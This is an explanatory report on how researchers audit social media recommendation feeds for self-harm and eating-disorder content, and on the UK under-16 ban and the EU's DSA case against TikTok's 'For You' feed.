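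The UK's ban on under-16s holding social media accounts starts on 26 May 2027. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, and nearly 200 platforms will have to comply or face fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to The News International's *UK social media ban for under-16s to take effect in May 2027* (2026). Self (2026) reported in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* that the government expects these platforms to include YouTube, X and Facebook, and will require "highly-effective age checks".

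Supporters can point to how little the existing age limits have achieved. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one of the five most widely used services in a month, although all five set a minimum age of 13. Some probably used YouTube through parent-supervised accounts, which YouTube allows. In May Ofcom had told the government that it would need a clearer legal basis to make platforms enforce their minimum ages with strong checks.

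Paige Collings and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued on Techdirt in July that the ban would do more harm than good. They said that no method of checking everyone's age is both reliable and private, and that young people would lose educational videos, news of local events and contact with distant friends. The privacy objection also applies to adults, because a platform can't identify under-16s without checking other users. The loss of contact could matter most to isolated teenagers, some of whom find support in the same feeds that harm them.

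Teenagers may also evade the age restrictions. The Youth Endowment Fund found that teenagers generally supported such restrictions, but those closest to violence said they would get around them. A 14-year-old who passes as an adult would not get the protections for children's feeds, and could get a worse feed than before. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds will keep their accounts, so their recommendations on TikTok or Instagram will still depend on the children's codes and how firmly Ofcom enforces them.

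## What the audits can and cannot prove

Somebody will have to measure whether the new British rules change what children see, and the methods used in the earlier cases would each measure a different part of this. A researcher may want to show that a feed can fill up with suicide videos, count how many teenagers have such a feed, show that the recommender system produced it, or show that it harmed someone. Campaigners and companies tend to treat evidence about one of these claims as if it settled another.

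| Method | What it shows best | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one real feed, as with Joanna | That a real person with a real history received the material | Treating someone who complained as a typical user |
| Invented accounts run by hand, as in the CCDH and Molly Rose Foundation tests | That the platform will recommend the material to an account of a given age | The researcher pursues the theme more single-mindedly than a user would |
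| Automated accounts, as in Amnesty's larger tests | That a certain behaviour changes the feed, if control accounts run alongside | Scripted viewing that no person would do |
| Panels and data donation, as with the eating-disorder patients | How common the material is in real feeds | Volunteers differ from other users, and their own choices shape their feeds |
| Leaked or compelled company records, as at Molly Russell's inquest | What the company knew, and sometimes cause, if it ran a randomised experiment | Outsiders see a selection of documents and may mistake a proposal for a practice |

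None of these methods measures harm unless researchers add something to it, such as symptom questionnaires repeated over several months.

If even one account registered to a 13-year-old receives instructions for self-harm, that proves the platform can send them to a child, but finding none does not rule it out. When 20 such accounts receive none, up to 14% of similar accounts could still be receiving them, at 95% confidence.

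### Small choices that change the result

Automated accounts have to watch some videos for longer than others to simulate an interest, and researchers can get this badly wrong. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, some bots in earlier tests played a smaller share of the length of videos they were meant to like than of videos they were meant to ignore. If an account meant to like cats plays half of each cat video and all of every other video, TikTok could stop recommending cat videos.

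The team's accounts had interests such as pets, food and gaming. When an account played all other videos to the end, watching videos on its favourite topics twice made only a slight difference, but watching them four times had a strong effect. The contrast with how an account treats the rest of its feed seems to matter a great deal. Amnesty's accounts also watched sad videos twice but skipped everything else, which is a much stronger signal.

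The team asked TikTok for its records of the accounts, which listed the videos watched almost exactly but lacked most of the likes and follows. Ordinary accounts had the same gap if their owners used TikTok's website, but not if they used the phone app. Someone testing the website could therefore conclude that likes have little effect when TikTok had not recorded them.

Audits need control accounts because feeds can change for everybody at once. Suppose sad videos rise from 4% to 12% of a test account's feed in a week when a popular singer dies. Without a control, the researcher would attribute all eight percentage points to the account's behaviour. If a control account that ignored sad videos went from 4% to 11% in the same week, personalisation explains about one point.

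A single control may not be enough, because feeds can differ even between accounts with identical instructions. In the repeat tests, the overlap in hashtags between the feeds of such American accounts averaged 11% and ranged from 2% to 28%.

An audit's labels can hide an improvement as well as exaggerate a problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100 videos in a feed praise starvation and 30 are about recovery. A researcher who counts both kinds as harmful, as CCDH did on TikTok, would report that 40% of the feed is harmful. If the platform then replaced the 10 videos praising starvation with 10 more about recovery, the figure would still be 40%, though most people would think the feed much safer.

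Another weakness is that software for labelling videos wrongly flags some harmless ones, which distorts an audit's results most when harmful videos are rare. A program that catches 90% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 5.9% of a feed in which 1% of videos are harmful. If the true share doubled to 2%, it would flag 6.7%. The first figure is nearly six times the true share, and the doubling appears as a rise of about a seventh.

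Like the 44-fold gap between patients' and healthy users' feeds, other relative figures need a base rate. If the share of self-harm videos rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 in every 10,000, someone who sees 200 videos a day goes from seeing one every 50 days to one every five. If the share only triples, from 2% to 6%, the same person goes from four a day to 12.

Even a well-designed test goes out of date. A study of TikTok published in 2022 found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but a later study found that by early 2025 watching videos had more influence. The later researchers could not always tell whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only the videos available to it, because earlier researchers had not published the lists of videos their accounts received. One earlier paper linked to code that was no longer available. The apparent fall in harmful recommendations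 in CCDH's YouTube tests may likewise reflect fewer uploads of harmful videos rather than a change in the algorithm.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the date. When the team measured similarity by the exact proportion of hashtags that videos shared, the feeds of accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as those of accounts in the same country. When it counted any shared hashtag, or part of one, as a match, feeds were about 65% similar between countries and 80–90% similar within the same country.

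Platforms also remove the accounts. TikTok banned five of the team's bots during the tests and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up there. Companies have good reason to ban bots, which people also use to manipulate elections, but researchers then get results only from the accounts that escaped detection.

### Separating the user's choices from the algorithm's

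Even with better bots, finding a feed full of extreme videos would not prove that recommendations led the user to watch more of them. The user may have wanted those videos, and might have watched even more without any recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) found a way to compare viewing with and without recommendations, and used it to test whether YouTube pushes people towards more partisan channels. Hosseinmardi and Ghasemian later worked on the 2026 TikTok study of accounts that searched for help.

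The researchers took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded. Only about 1% of all histories in the data showed far-right viewing patterns, so the researchers oversampled that group, which supplied 93 of the 125.

For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One account then continued with the 60 videos the real person had watched next. The other three became "counterfactual bots", which ignored the person's later choices and followed a simple rule:

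- play the top recommendation in the sidebar every time;
- play a random video from the sidebar;
- play a random video from the homepage.

The team gave each video a score based on its channel's politics, with zero for neutral and higher scores further to the right. It then subtracted one average from the other:

user's preference = average score of the person's own videos − average score of the videos chosen by the rule

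If the person scored 0.20 and the bot 0.12 (invented numbers), the difference would be +0.08, meaning that the person went further right than the recommendations alone would have led them. A negative difference would mean that YouTube's recommendations were more extreme than the person's own viewing.

Under all three rules, accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the real people did, and the gap was largest for the people who watched the most far-right material. There was little difference for viewers of centrist channels. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

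The team also studied bursts, when someone watched several far-right videos close together. After a burst, people went on to watch more partisan videos than bots with the same history did. This suggests the burst reflected a change in the person's interests rather than an overreaction by YouTube.

In a second experiment, accounts played 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 of the centrist's videos, the sidebar had adjusted completely, however long the far-right history was. The homepage took longer, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Facebook's suggested posts do not depend on a video the user has just opened, so they are probably more like YouTube's homepage than its sidebar. Joanna's week of clicking "I don't want to see this" may therefore have been too short.

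These results cast serious doubt on the popular claim that recommendation algorithms push people towards extremes. CCDH's test of YouTube could not have detected a moderating effect, because it did not compare the recommendations with a real viewer's behaviour.

But the results don't transfer easily to fear or illness. They concern desktop users of YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its system to reduce borderline content. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. And the subtraction would count a video someone watched in dread as a preference.

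"Preference" also covers more than free choice, because the real people saw YouTube's recommendations as they watched, and earlier recommendations may have shaped some of their tastes. The experiment therefore compares someone who chooses among recommendations with someone who obeys them. It can't show what the person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

Researchers could adapt the method to distressing material. They might copy a patient's donated TikTok history to two accounts. One account would repeat the patient's later pauses and skips, and the other would watch the same share of every video. If the second feed stayed almost as full of dieting videos as the first, the patient's later behaviour would not explain those videos. The French test and the later work by Kaplan and colleagues already used copied histories, so the main difficulty would probably be finding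 patients willing to donate theirs.

### What real users' records show

Panel studies had already cast doubt on the rabbit-hole account of YouTube. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, people did not on average watch more radical material as the months passed or as a session went on, and those who watched it on YouTube tended to read similar material elsewhere. However, a panel usually records only the videos people opened, so it can miss extreme recommendations they ignored.

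Data donation works better on TikTok, where the app plays each recommendation unless the user swipes it away. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) built a website where people could donate the records they had requested from TikTok, and gathered 9.2 million video views from 347 users.

These users watched about 45% of each video on average, and that share stayed stable over time, although they spent more minutes a day on the app. If TikTok had steadily narrowed each user's feed to the videos they found hardest to stop watching, the share should have risen. This is only indirect evidence, because people may also swipe faster as they get used to the app, and the study didn't cover distressing videos in particular.

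*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues that used both donated records and bots, and could link only 30–50% of the videos to users' interests or earlier actions. The later paper's own tests found a similar figure, about 36%, for bots with an interest in certain topics. A typical TikTok feed therefore seems much more mixed than the 96% harmful feed that the Molly Rose Foundation produced by watching one recommended video after another, although a third of a feed is still a lot if the topic is suicide.

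Averages can also hide the most affected users. Suppose that 1 user in 100 has a feed in which half of the videos are about self-harm, and everyone else sees none. The average share is 0.5%, which sounds harmless, and a random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of the affected users. Researchers who want to study such feeds have to look for the affected users, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with far-right viewers and Griffiths and colleagues with eating-disorder patients.

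Such cases are hard to find through volunteers. The donation website sensibly let users anonymise and customise their records before sending them, but someone ashamed of a week of self-harm videos could presumably leave that week out.

### From exposure to harm

Even a perfect record of what people saw would not show whether the material hurt them, because unhappy people may seek out distressing material and it may also make them unhappier.

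Kelly and Sharot (2025), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, found evidence that mood and browsing affect each other. Among more than 1,000 people who shared their browsing histories, those with poorer mental health read more negative web pages. In an experiment, participants assigned to read negative pages felt worse afterward and, when free to browse, chose more negative pages than the others did. This feedback loop can arise without a recommender system, but a feed that learns from such choices could plausibly strengthen it. The experiment used web pages and measured short-term mood, so it does not show that a feed makes anyone ill.

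Longer-term evidence also exists, but it is less specific. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use the following year.

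Comparing each child with themselves over time rules out fixed differences such as family background, but not changes such as a new school or a bully. The study recorded how long children said they spent on social media but not what they saw there, so ten minutes of self-harm videos counted the same as ten minutes of football.

An experiment can address the first of these objections. Working with Meta, Allcott and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 35,000 adult users to leave Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six before the 2020 US election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*). Those who stayed away longer reported feeling slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

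This is a small average effect of a whole app, and we can infer little from it about a depressed teenager whose feed is full of despair. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that 3% of users improved by two standard deviations and the rest didn't change. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The evidence on how distressing feeds affect people who are already unwell is still mostly correlational. Researchers can't ethically assign depressed teenagers to watch self-harm videos, and the body-image experiment on TikTok videos excluded anyone who had ever had an eating-disorder diagnosis. But researchers could randomly remove distressing videos from some patients' feeds and see whether those patients improved. Platforms could easily run this experiment, while outsiders would need a platform's cooperation or software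 that filters the feed on the patient's own device.

It is therefore reasonable to think that these feeds harm some vulnerable users, but not to estimate how many. Regulators don't always need that estimate. They require manufacturers to fix some hazards without first counting the injured, and a 13-year-old loses very little when content that encourages starvation is removed from their feed. A rule against sad videos in general would need better evidence, since some users find comfort in them.

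### Platforms and outside researchers

Researchers can answer these questions only with data that the platforms control, and Facebook has shut down two projects that collected it through volunteers. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran one of them, the Ad Observatory, whose browser extension copied the political adverts that volunteers saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying the extension broke its rules and put people's privacy at risk. It also cited an order from the FTC, but an FTC official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

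AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded their Instagram feeds. It ended the project in July 2021, saying that Facebook had threatened action over a breach of Facebook's terms. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

The privacy argument has some force for ordinary posts, because the volunteer's friends haven't agreed to take part. It is much weaker for adverts, which companies pay to show to strangers.

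Official tools have become scarcer too. X ended academics' free access to its data interface in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) argues that outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether new protections for children work. She has a stake in the argument as lead author of a report for a taskforce on data access, but the gap in the British evidence since July 2025 supports her.

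In the EU, the DSA gives researchers who study systemic risks, including risks to minors and mental health, a right to access the largest platforms' public data. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data, if they meet conditions on independence and data security. This could include records of what a system recommended, which a proper test of amplification needs. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* argues that the DSA also permits bots for such research, even where a platform's terms forbid them.

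Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that a breach of the DSA can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission imposed the first fine, which was far below that limit, in December 2025. It ordered X to pay €120 million for breaking the transparency rules, partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data. X is challenging the decision, and the US government has said it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

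In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often produced partial or unreliable data, as SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports. Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*. TikTok said that the demand to loosen its safeguards conflicted with the GDPR.

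On 30 November 2026 Meta made binding commitments to settle other parts of its case. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), they cover how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. They do not improve researchers' access to data. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes on a conference talk that September, Bruns (2026) called the right of access helpful but "not a perfect solution".

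Companies can also resist a regulator with legal powers. In October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's demands for data under the Online Safety Act. According to Stanciuc's *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (2026), X called them "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. If the companies succeed in narrowing the demands, Ofcom will have to rely more on surveys and the companies' own summaries.

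### The American visa bans

The US government has also put pressure on researchers. On 23 December 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, barred five Europeans from the country, saying they had led efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring Americans. One was Imran Ahmed of CCDH, the group whose YouTube and TikTok tests are described above. The others were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Clare Melford, whose organisation rated news sites for disinformation risk; and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps people who face abuse online.

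Ahmed already lived in the United States as a permanent resident, and Rubio had decided four days earlier that the government could deport him. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the reasons were CCDH's research on hate and disinformation and its campaigns to make platforms and advertisers act on it, not the eating-disorder tests. Another court quickly issued a temporary order against his detention.

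CCDH campaigns as well as measures, which is a good reason to check its labels and arithmetic. But a threat of deportation can discourage careful researchers as easily as careless ones. The State Department had also told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to try to find such applicants ineligible.

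The coalition that sued has about 500 members in 47 countries and began in 2022 after Meta's dispute with the New York University researchers. It told the court that some members without American citizenship had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave. This evidence comes from the coalition's own complaint and staff, and studies that researchers never started would be hard to count.

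On 14 July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it targeted people for their views on content moderation. The government could still win, and a foreign researcher would have to consider that before taking a job on a two-year study of American teenagers' feeds.

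## The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The DSA lets the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, demand a platform's internal documents and data, so it does not have to rely on volunteers and invented accounts. It used this power to investigate TikTok. On 6 November 2026 it announced its preliminary finding that TikTok breaches the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed (press release IP/26/2361, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

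Officials said the preliminary finding against TikTok was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based ranking, and that they knew of no similar case elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, on the news site The Record). A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can contest, so TikTok does not yet have to change anything.

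### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The accusation is based on two articles of the DSA that apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider whether and how its recommender system contributes to them.

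Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found, using measures that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and suited to the particular risk. The article's examples include changing the design of the service and testing and adapting its algorithms.

Neither article bans sad videos or engagement-based ranking, or limits how much of a feed one theme may fill. The company first decides what the risks are and what to do about them, and the Commission then judges its work. This is a sensible way to regulate feeds that change every few months, but the company making the first assessment also earns money from the feed.

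The Commission also has less to prove than a plaintiff claiming that a feed made someone ill. It has to show that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk poorly or did too little about it.

### The two findings

Under Article 34, the Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, according to Martin, but the Commission thought the company had not analysed them properly.

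The second finding, under Article 35, is that TikTok's countermeasures do not work well enough. The Commission told journalists that TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the press release explains that the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to users' requests to see less of something.

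This would explain much of what outsiders had observed. According to TikTok's description of its controls, to reject a video a user has to press and hold on it, then pick "Not interested" from a menu. Someone might do that five times in an evening while watching 200 videos, each of which gives the system a viewing time. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a rejected theme often came back once an account started watching it again, and Joanna had a similar experience on Facebook. The Commission says it has now found the same weakness, this time with access to the company's internal records, which were not available for either of those tests.

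The Commission says the measures "do not sufficiently reduce" repetition, but it has not published a figure that would be sufficient, and TikTok could fairly ask for one. If TikTok halved the share of dieting videos in a vulnerable user's feed from 30% to 15%, for example, the Commission could still consider the feed a rabbit hole.

### What the investigators examined

Officials said psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists had helped them analyse about 20,000 videos. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. Their examples included "what I eat in a day", a trend in which people film their meals, and "SkinnyTok", which celebrates being very thin.

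This choice makes TikTok's usual defence irrelevant, since that defence relies on the share of rule-breaking videos the company removes. The choice also let officials stress that they were not asking TikTok to remove any videos.

TikTok delivered about 20,000 videos in three and a half months to the average eating-disorder patient studied by Griffiths and colleagues. That count matters less than how many accounts or users received the videos, what those users had done beforehand, and whether there were control accounts. The videos would be much weaker evidence if they went to 20 accounts with similar habits than if they went to 2,000 ordinary users.

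The Commission has not published those details. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their testing tools and had to keep the methods secret so that platforms could not game them. One added that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible, because an investigator can compare a feed's inputs and outputs without reading the code, as Amnesty did with its copied histories. The secrecy is also reasonable, because Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test, and a platform that knew exactly how a regulator's test accounts behaved could do something similar.

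Outsiders cannot yet check how strong the Commission's evidence is. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and challenge the evidence in it. The DSA requires the Commission to publish its final decisions, with confidential parts removed.

### Why repetition is the alleged harm

A single video of a thin woman's lunch is harmless to nearly everyone, but the Commission objects to TikTok following it with many more. An official told journalists that people who get "a chain of hundreds or even thousands of videos" end up in a rabbit hole that damages their mental well-being.

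*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, gives some idea of the harm the Commission has in mind. It lists sadness or anxiety, body dissatisfaction, lower self-esteem and the worsening of an existing eating disorder.

A run of videos on one theme could do more harm than any of them would alone. A girl who sees one person skip breakfast may think it odd, but after the fiftieth she may think everybody does it. The videos also displace others that might have cheered her up or changed the subject. And someone trying not to think about food will find that hard if every third video shows food.

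All of this is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce. The body-image experiment that Hogg described found an immediate effect from one short run of videos. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to show one group 20 dieting videos in a row and another group the same 20 scattered among 200 others, then compare the two groups over several weeks.

The case is also open to an objection of principle, because it requires a judgement about content even though the Commission says it is not about removing any. Repetition is much of what makes a personalised feed useful. A teenager learning the guitar may want hundreds of guitar videos, and a newly diagnosed diabetic may be grateful for a long series on what other diabetics eat. Somebody therefore has to decide that repetition is dangerous for videos about body image but not for videos about guitars. That judgement seems defensible,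 because a month of "SkinnyTok" can harm a person much more than a month of guitar lessons.

### TikTok's account of the risk

Before the Commission accused it, TikTok had acknowledged in its DSA risk report for 2025 that recommendations based on a user's interests and past engagement may narrow what the user sees. It also acknowledged that repeated viewing may affect well-being even if the videos comply with its rules. TikTok called this problem "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026) analyses the report in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

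TikTok discussed minors and adults separately. By minors it meant users with a declared age of 13 to 17, so a 14-year-old who entered a date of birth that made them 18 or older would count as an adult. For adults, TikTok traced the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". That wording emphasizes users' habits, although Article 34 specifically requires platforms to consider the design of their recommender systems.

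TikTok then rated the harm's severity "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely", which gave an inherent risk of "Medium-High" before countermeasures. It rated the risk remaining after its countermeasures "Medium".

This rating is hard to interpret because it covers a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks". As well as Concentrated Content, the category includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges. If TikTok got much better at removing videos of children choking themselves for a dare, the category would deserve a lower rating, even with no change to a depressed user's feed.

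Isola also points out that TikTok published little of what it found when it examined the videos users receive after a first viewing. She wants to know how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme and whether the sequence keeps people on the app longer. TikTok may have given the Commission more than it made public, since the DSA allows companies to leave confidential information out of what they publish. But the Commission found the analysis inadequate even after obtaining internal documents.

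### Dispersion

TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models. These are supposed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that TikTok's rules allow but that may cause problems with repeated viewing. They do roughly the same job as the diversity rules that many recommender systems apply in re-ranking. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, writing only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

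The missing number matters because breaking up a series of videos doesn't necessarily reduce their total. If a rule required at least four other videos between any two about dieting, a user who watches 200 videos a day would never see two dieting videos in a row, but could still see 40 a day, or about 1,200 a month. Even if the platform fully complied, the user could still receive the "hundreds or even thousands" that worried the official.

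The rule's effect also depends on how TikTok defines a theme. If dieting, workouts, weighing scales and "what I eat in a day" count as four themes, the rule would allow the feed to show one video on each, followed by one unrelated video, so four-fifths of the videos would concern the user's body. If they count as one theme, the limit would be a fifth.

In Amnesty's French test, the researchers saw no sign that TikTok was breaking up the stream of sad videos. The Commission accepts that the measures exist but objects that they achieve too little. Both can be true, because Amnesty's researcher watched every sad video twice and skipped the rest, which could overwhelm a weak safeguard.

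### Numbers that do not measure repetition

Isola's main criticism is of TikTok's evidence that its measures work. TikTok supported the "Medium" rating with the number of videos it had removed under its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so removal figures can't show whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme.

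TikTok reported how many people had used the tools that users operate themselves, but this doesn't measure whether the tools worked. If a million people press "not interested", the figure is the same whether the theme disappears for good or returns to all their feeds ten days later. A high figure could even be a sign of dissatisfaction, because people who are happy with their feeds have little reason to look for the button.

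A proper measure would follow feeds over time. For a sample of users, TikTok could record the largest share of each user's feed that any one sensitive theme reached in a week, then report how many users went above 10%, 20% or 50%. These counts would be more useful than an average, which would hide a small group with very concentrated feeds. TikTok could do the same for users who had pressed "not interested", one week and four weeks afterwards.

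To measure how much of any improvement came from dispersion, TikTok would need a comparison group of users without it, and it seems to have had one. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, according to which the company withheld some design changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The changes were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos related to sadness and suicide.

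Companies routinely withhold a new feature from some users to measure its effect, but this is much harder to justify for a feature the company thinks protects children than for a new button. This does not mean the changes would have saved Nasca's life. But if TikTok randomly chose which users would not get them, it could have compared those users' feeds with everyone else's and measured fairly precisely how much its safeguards reduced repetition. That comparison would have supported its public case for the "Medium" rating far better than a count of removals.

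### What the Commission wants TikTok to change

At this stage the Commission wants TikTok to base the "For You" feed more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. An Associated Press report, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), lists most of these changes.

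Easier controls and regular tests would have no downside for users, though the Commission has not explained what it wants TikTok to test or who should run the tests. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie suggests an independent audit with published results.

The demand to drop viewing time is the radical one, because TikTok's feed depends on it more than most feeds do. According to Narayanan, users actively engage with a little over 5% of the videos TikTok recommends. Someone who sees 200 videos a day therefore gives TikTok 200 viewing times but only around ten likes, comments or shares. Without viewing times, TikTok might need weeks to learn what it now learns in a day or two, and new users would probably see more videos that are popular overall.

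People who rarely press any buttons would lose the most. Some don't bother, but others have good reasons. A gay teenager in a hostile family, for example, may watch videos about coming out and never dare to like one. *Recommended Content in TikTok*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, credits the recommender system with helping young people find supportive communities and reducing the stigma of mental illness. Some of these young people presumably wouldn't have known what to search for, or would have been too embarrassed to ask.

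The best argument for removing viewing time from TikTok's recommender is the possible benefit to people with eating disorders. If viewing time explains most of the extra dieting videos that TikTok showed them, as Griffiths and colleagues' review suggests, removing it would help them considerably, because they would no longer have to look away from a frightening or tempting video to avoid getting another.

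Removing viewing time from TikTok's formula would not help everyone. A user who liked every distressing video, as CCDH's researchers did, would still get more of the same. Likes, shares and saves are also ambiguous. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people may like or share a video because they think the subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise it later. The formula would have to put more weight on such reactions, and Facebook's experience after 2018 suggests that rewarding comments and reshares can favour posts that start arguments.

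Asking users what they want to see can also fail. Instagram's prompt let the Molly Rose Foundation's test account ask for more posts about suicide. The approach works badly for the few topics on which an ill person's answer may be a symptom of their illness.

A recommender system can use viewing time both as a reaction to predict and as evidence for predicting other reactions. TikTok could give predicted viewing time a weight of zero in its final score and still use a history of long pauses on dieting videos to predict that the user will like the next one. The Commission's wording seems broad enough to cover both uses, but an order that mentioned only the score would still allow the second.

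A narrower remedy might keep most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. TikTok could ignore viewing time only for the themes on which it already applies dispersion, and keep using it for topics such as guitars and football, or it could ignore viewing time only for minors. It would need to label videos correctly for the first option and know which users are minors for the second. It could also switch viewing time off for everyone by default and let adults switch it back on. The easiest way to choose between these options would be to try each on a random sample of users for a few months and compare what they see, how long they stay and how they feel.

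Any version would cost TikTok money if people used the app less, as the official who said the case was "addressing a business model" evidently understood. But a fall in use would not prove that users were worse off, because they would have enjoyed some of the lost minutes and regretted others.

### TikTok's reply and the possible fine

TikTok rejected the findings. It said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture and our commitment to user safety". It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", according to AsiaOne's reprint of a Reuters story, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

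The statement did not specify which claims about TikTok's architecture were wrong. If the Commission has overestimated the weight TikTok gives to viewing time, the company could show this from its own records. TikTok will find it harder to deny that repetition is a risk, because it acknowledged that risk in its own report.

TikTok can now examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The case could also end in a settlement, as another part of the TikTok investigation did in December 2025, when the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company on advertising transparency.

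If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, possibly in 2027. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that the company hoped to earn as much as $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie puts the maximum fine at around €10 billion.

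An actual fine would probably be much smaller. X's €120 million fine is a little over 1% of that maximum. An order to redesign the feed could cost TikTok more than the fine, because any loss of advertising revenue would recur every year.

The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes after opening its investigation on 19 February 2024. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains that users remain exposed in the meantime, and notes that the DSA allows interim measures when there is a risk of serious harm. The Commission could perhaps justify an interim order to make the effect of the "not interested" button last longer. Ordering TikTok to stop using viewing time before it has had a chance to respond would be a much bigger step, and a court might well suspend the order.

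### The findings on addictive design

The November findings are the fifth set of preliminary findings in the TikTok investigation and the third in 2026. Meta received a set of preliminary findings on the design of its apps in July.

| Date | Company | Subject of the preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts |
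| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Rabbit holes in the "For You" feed |

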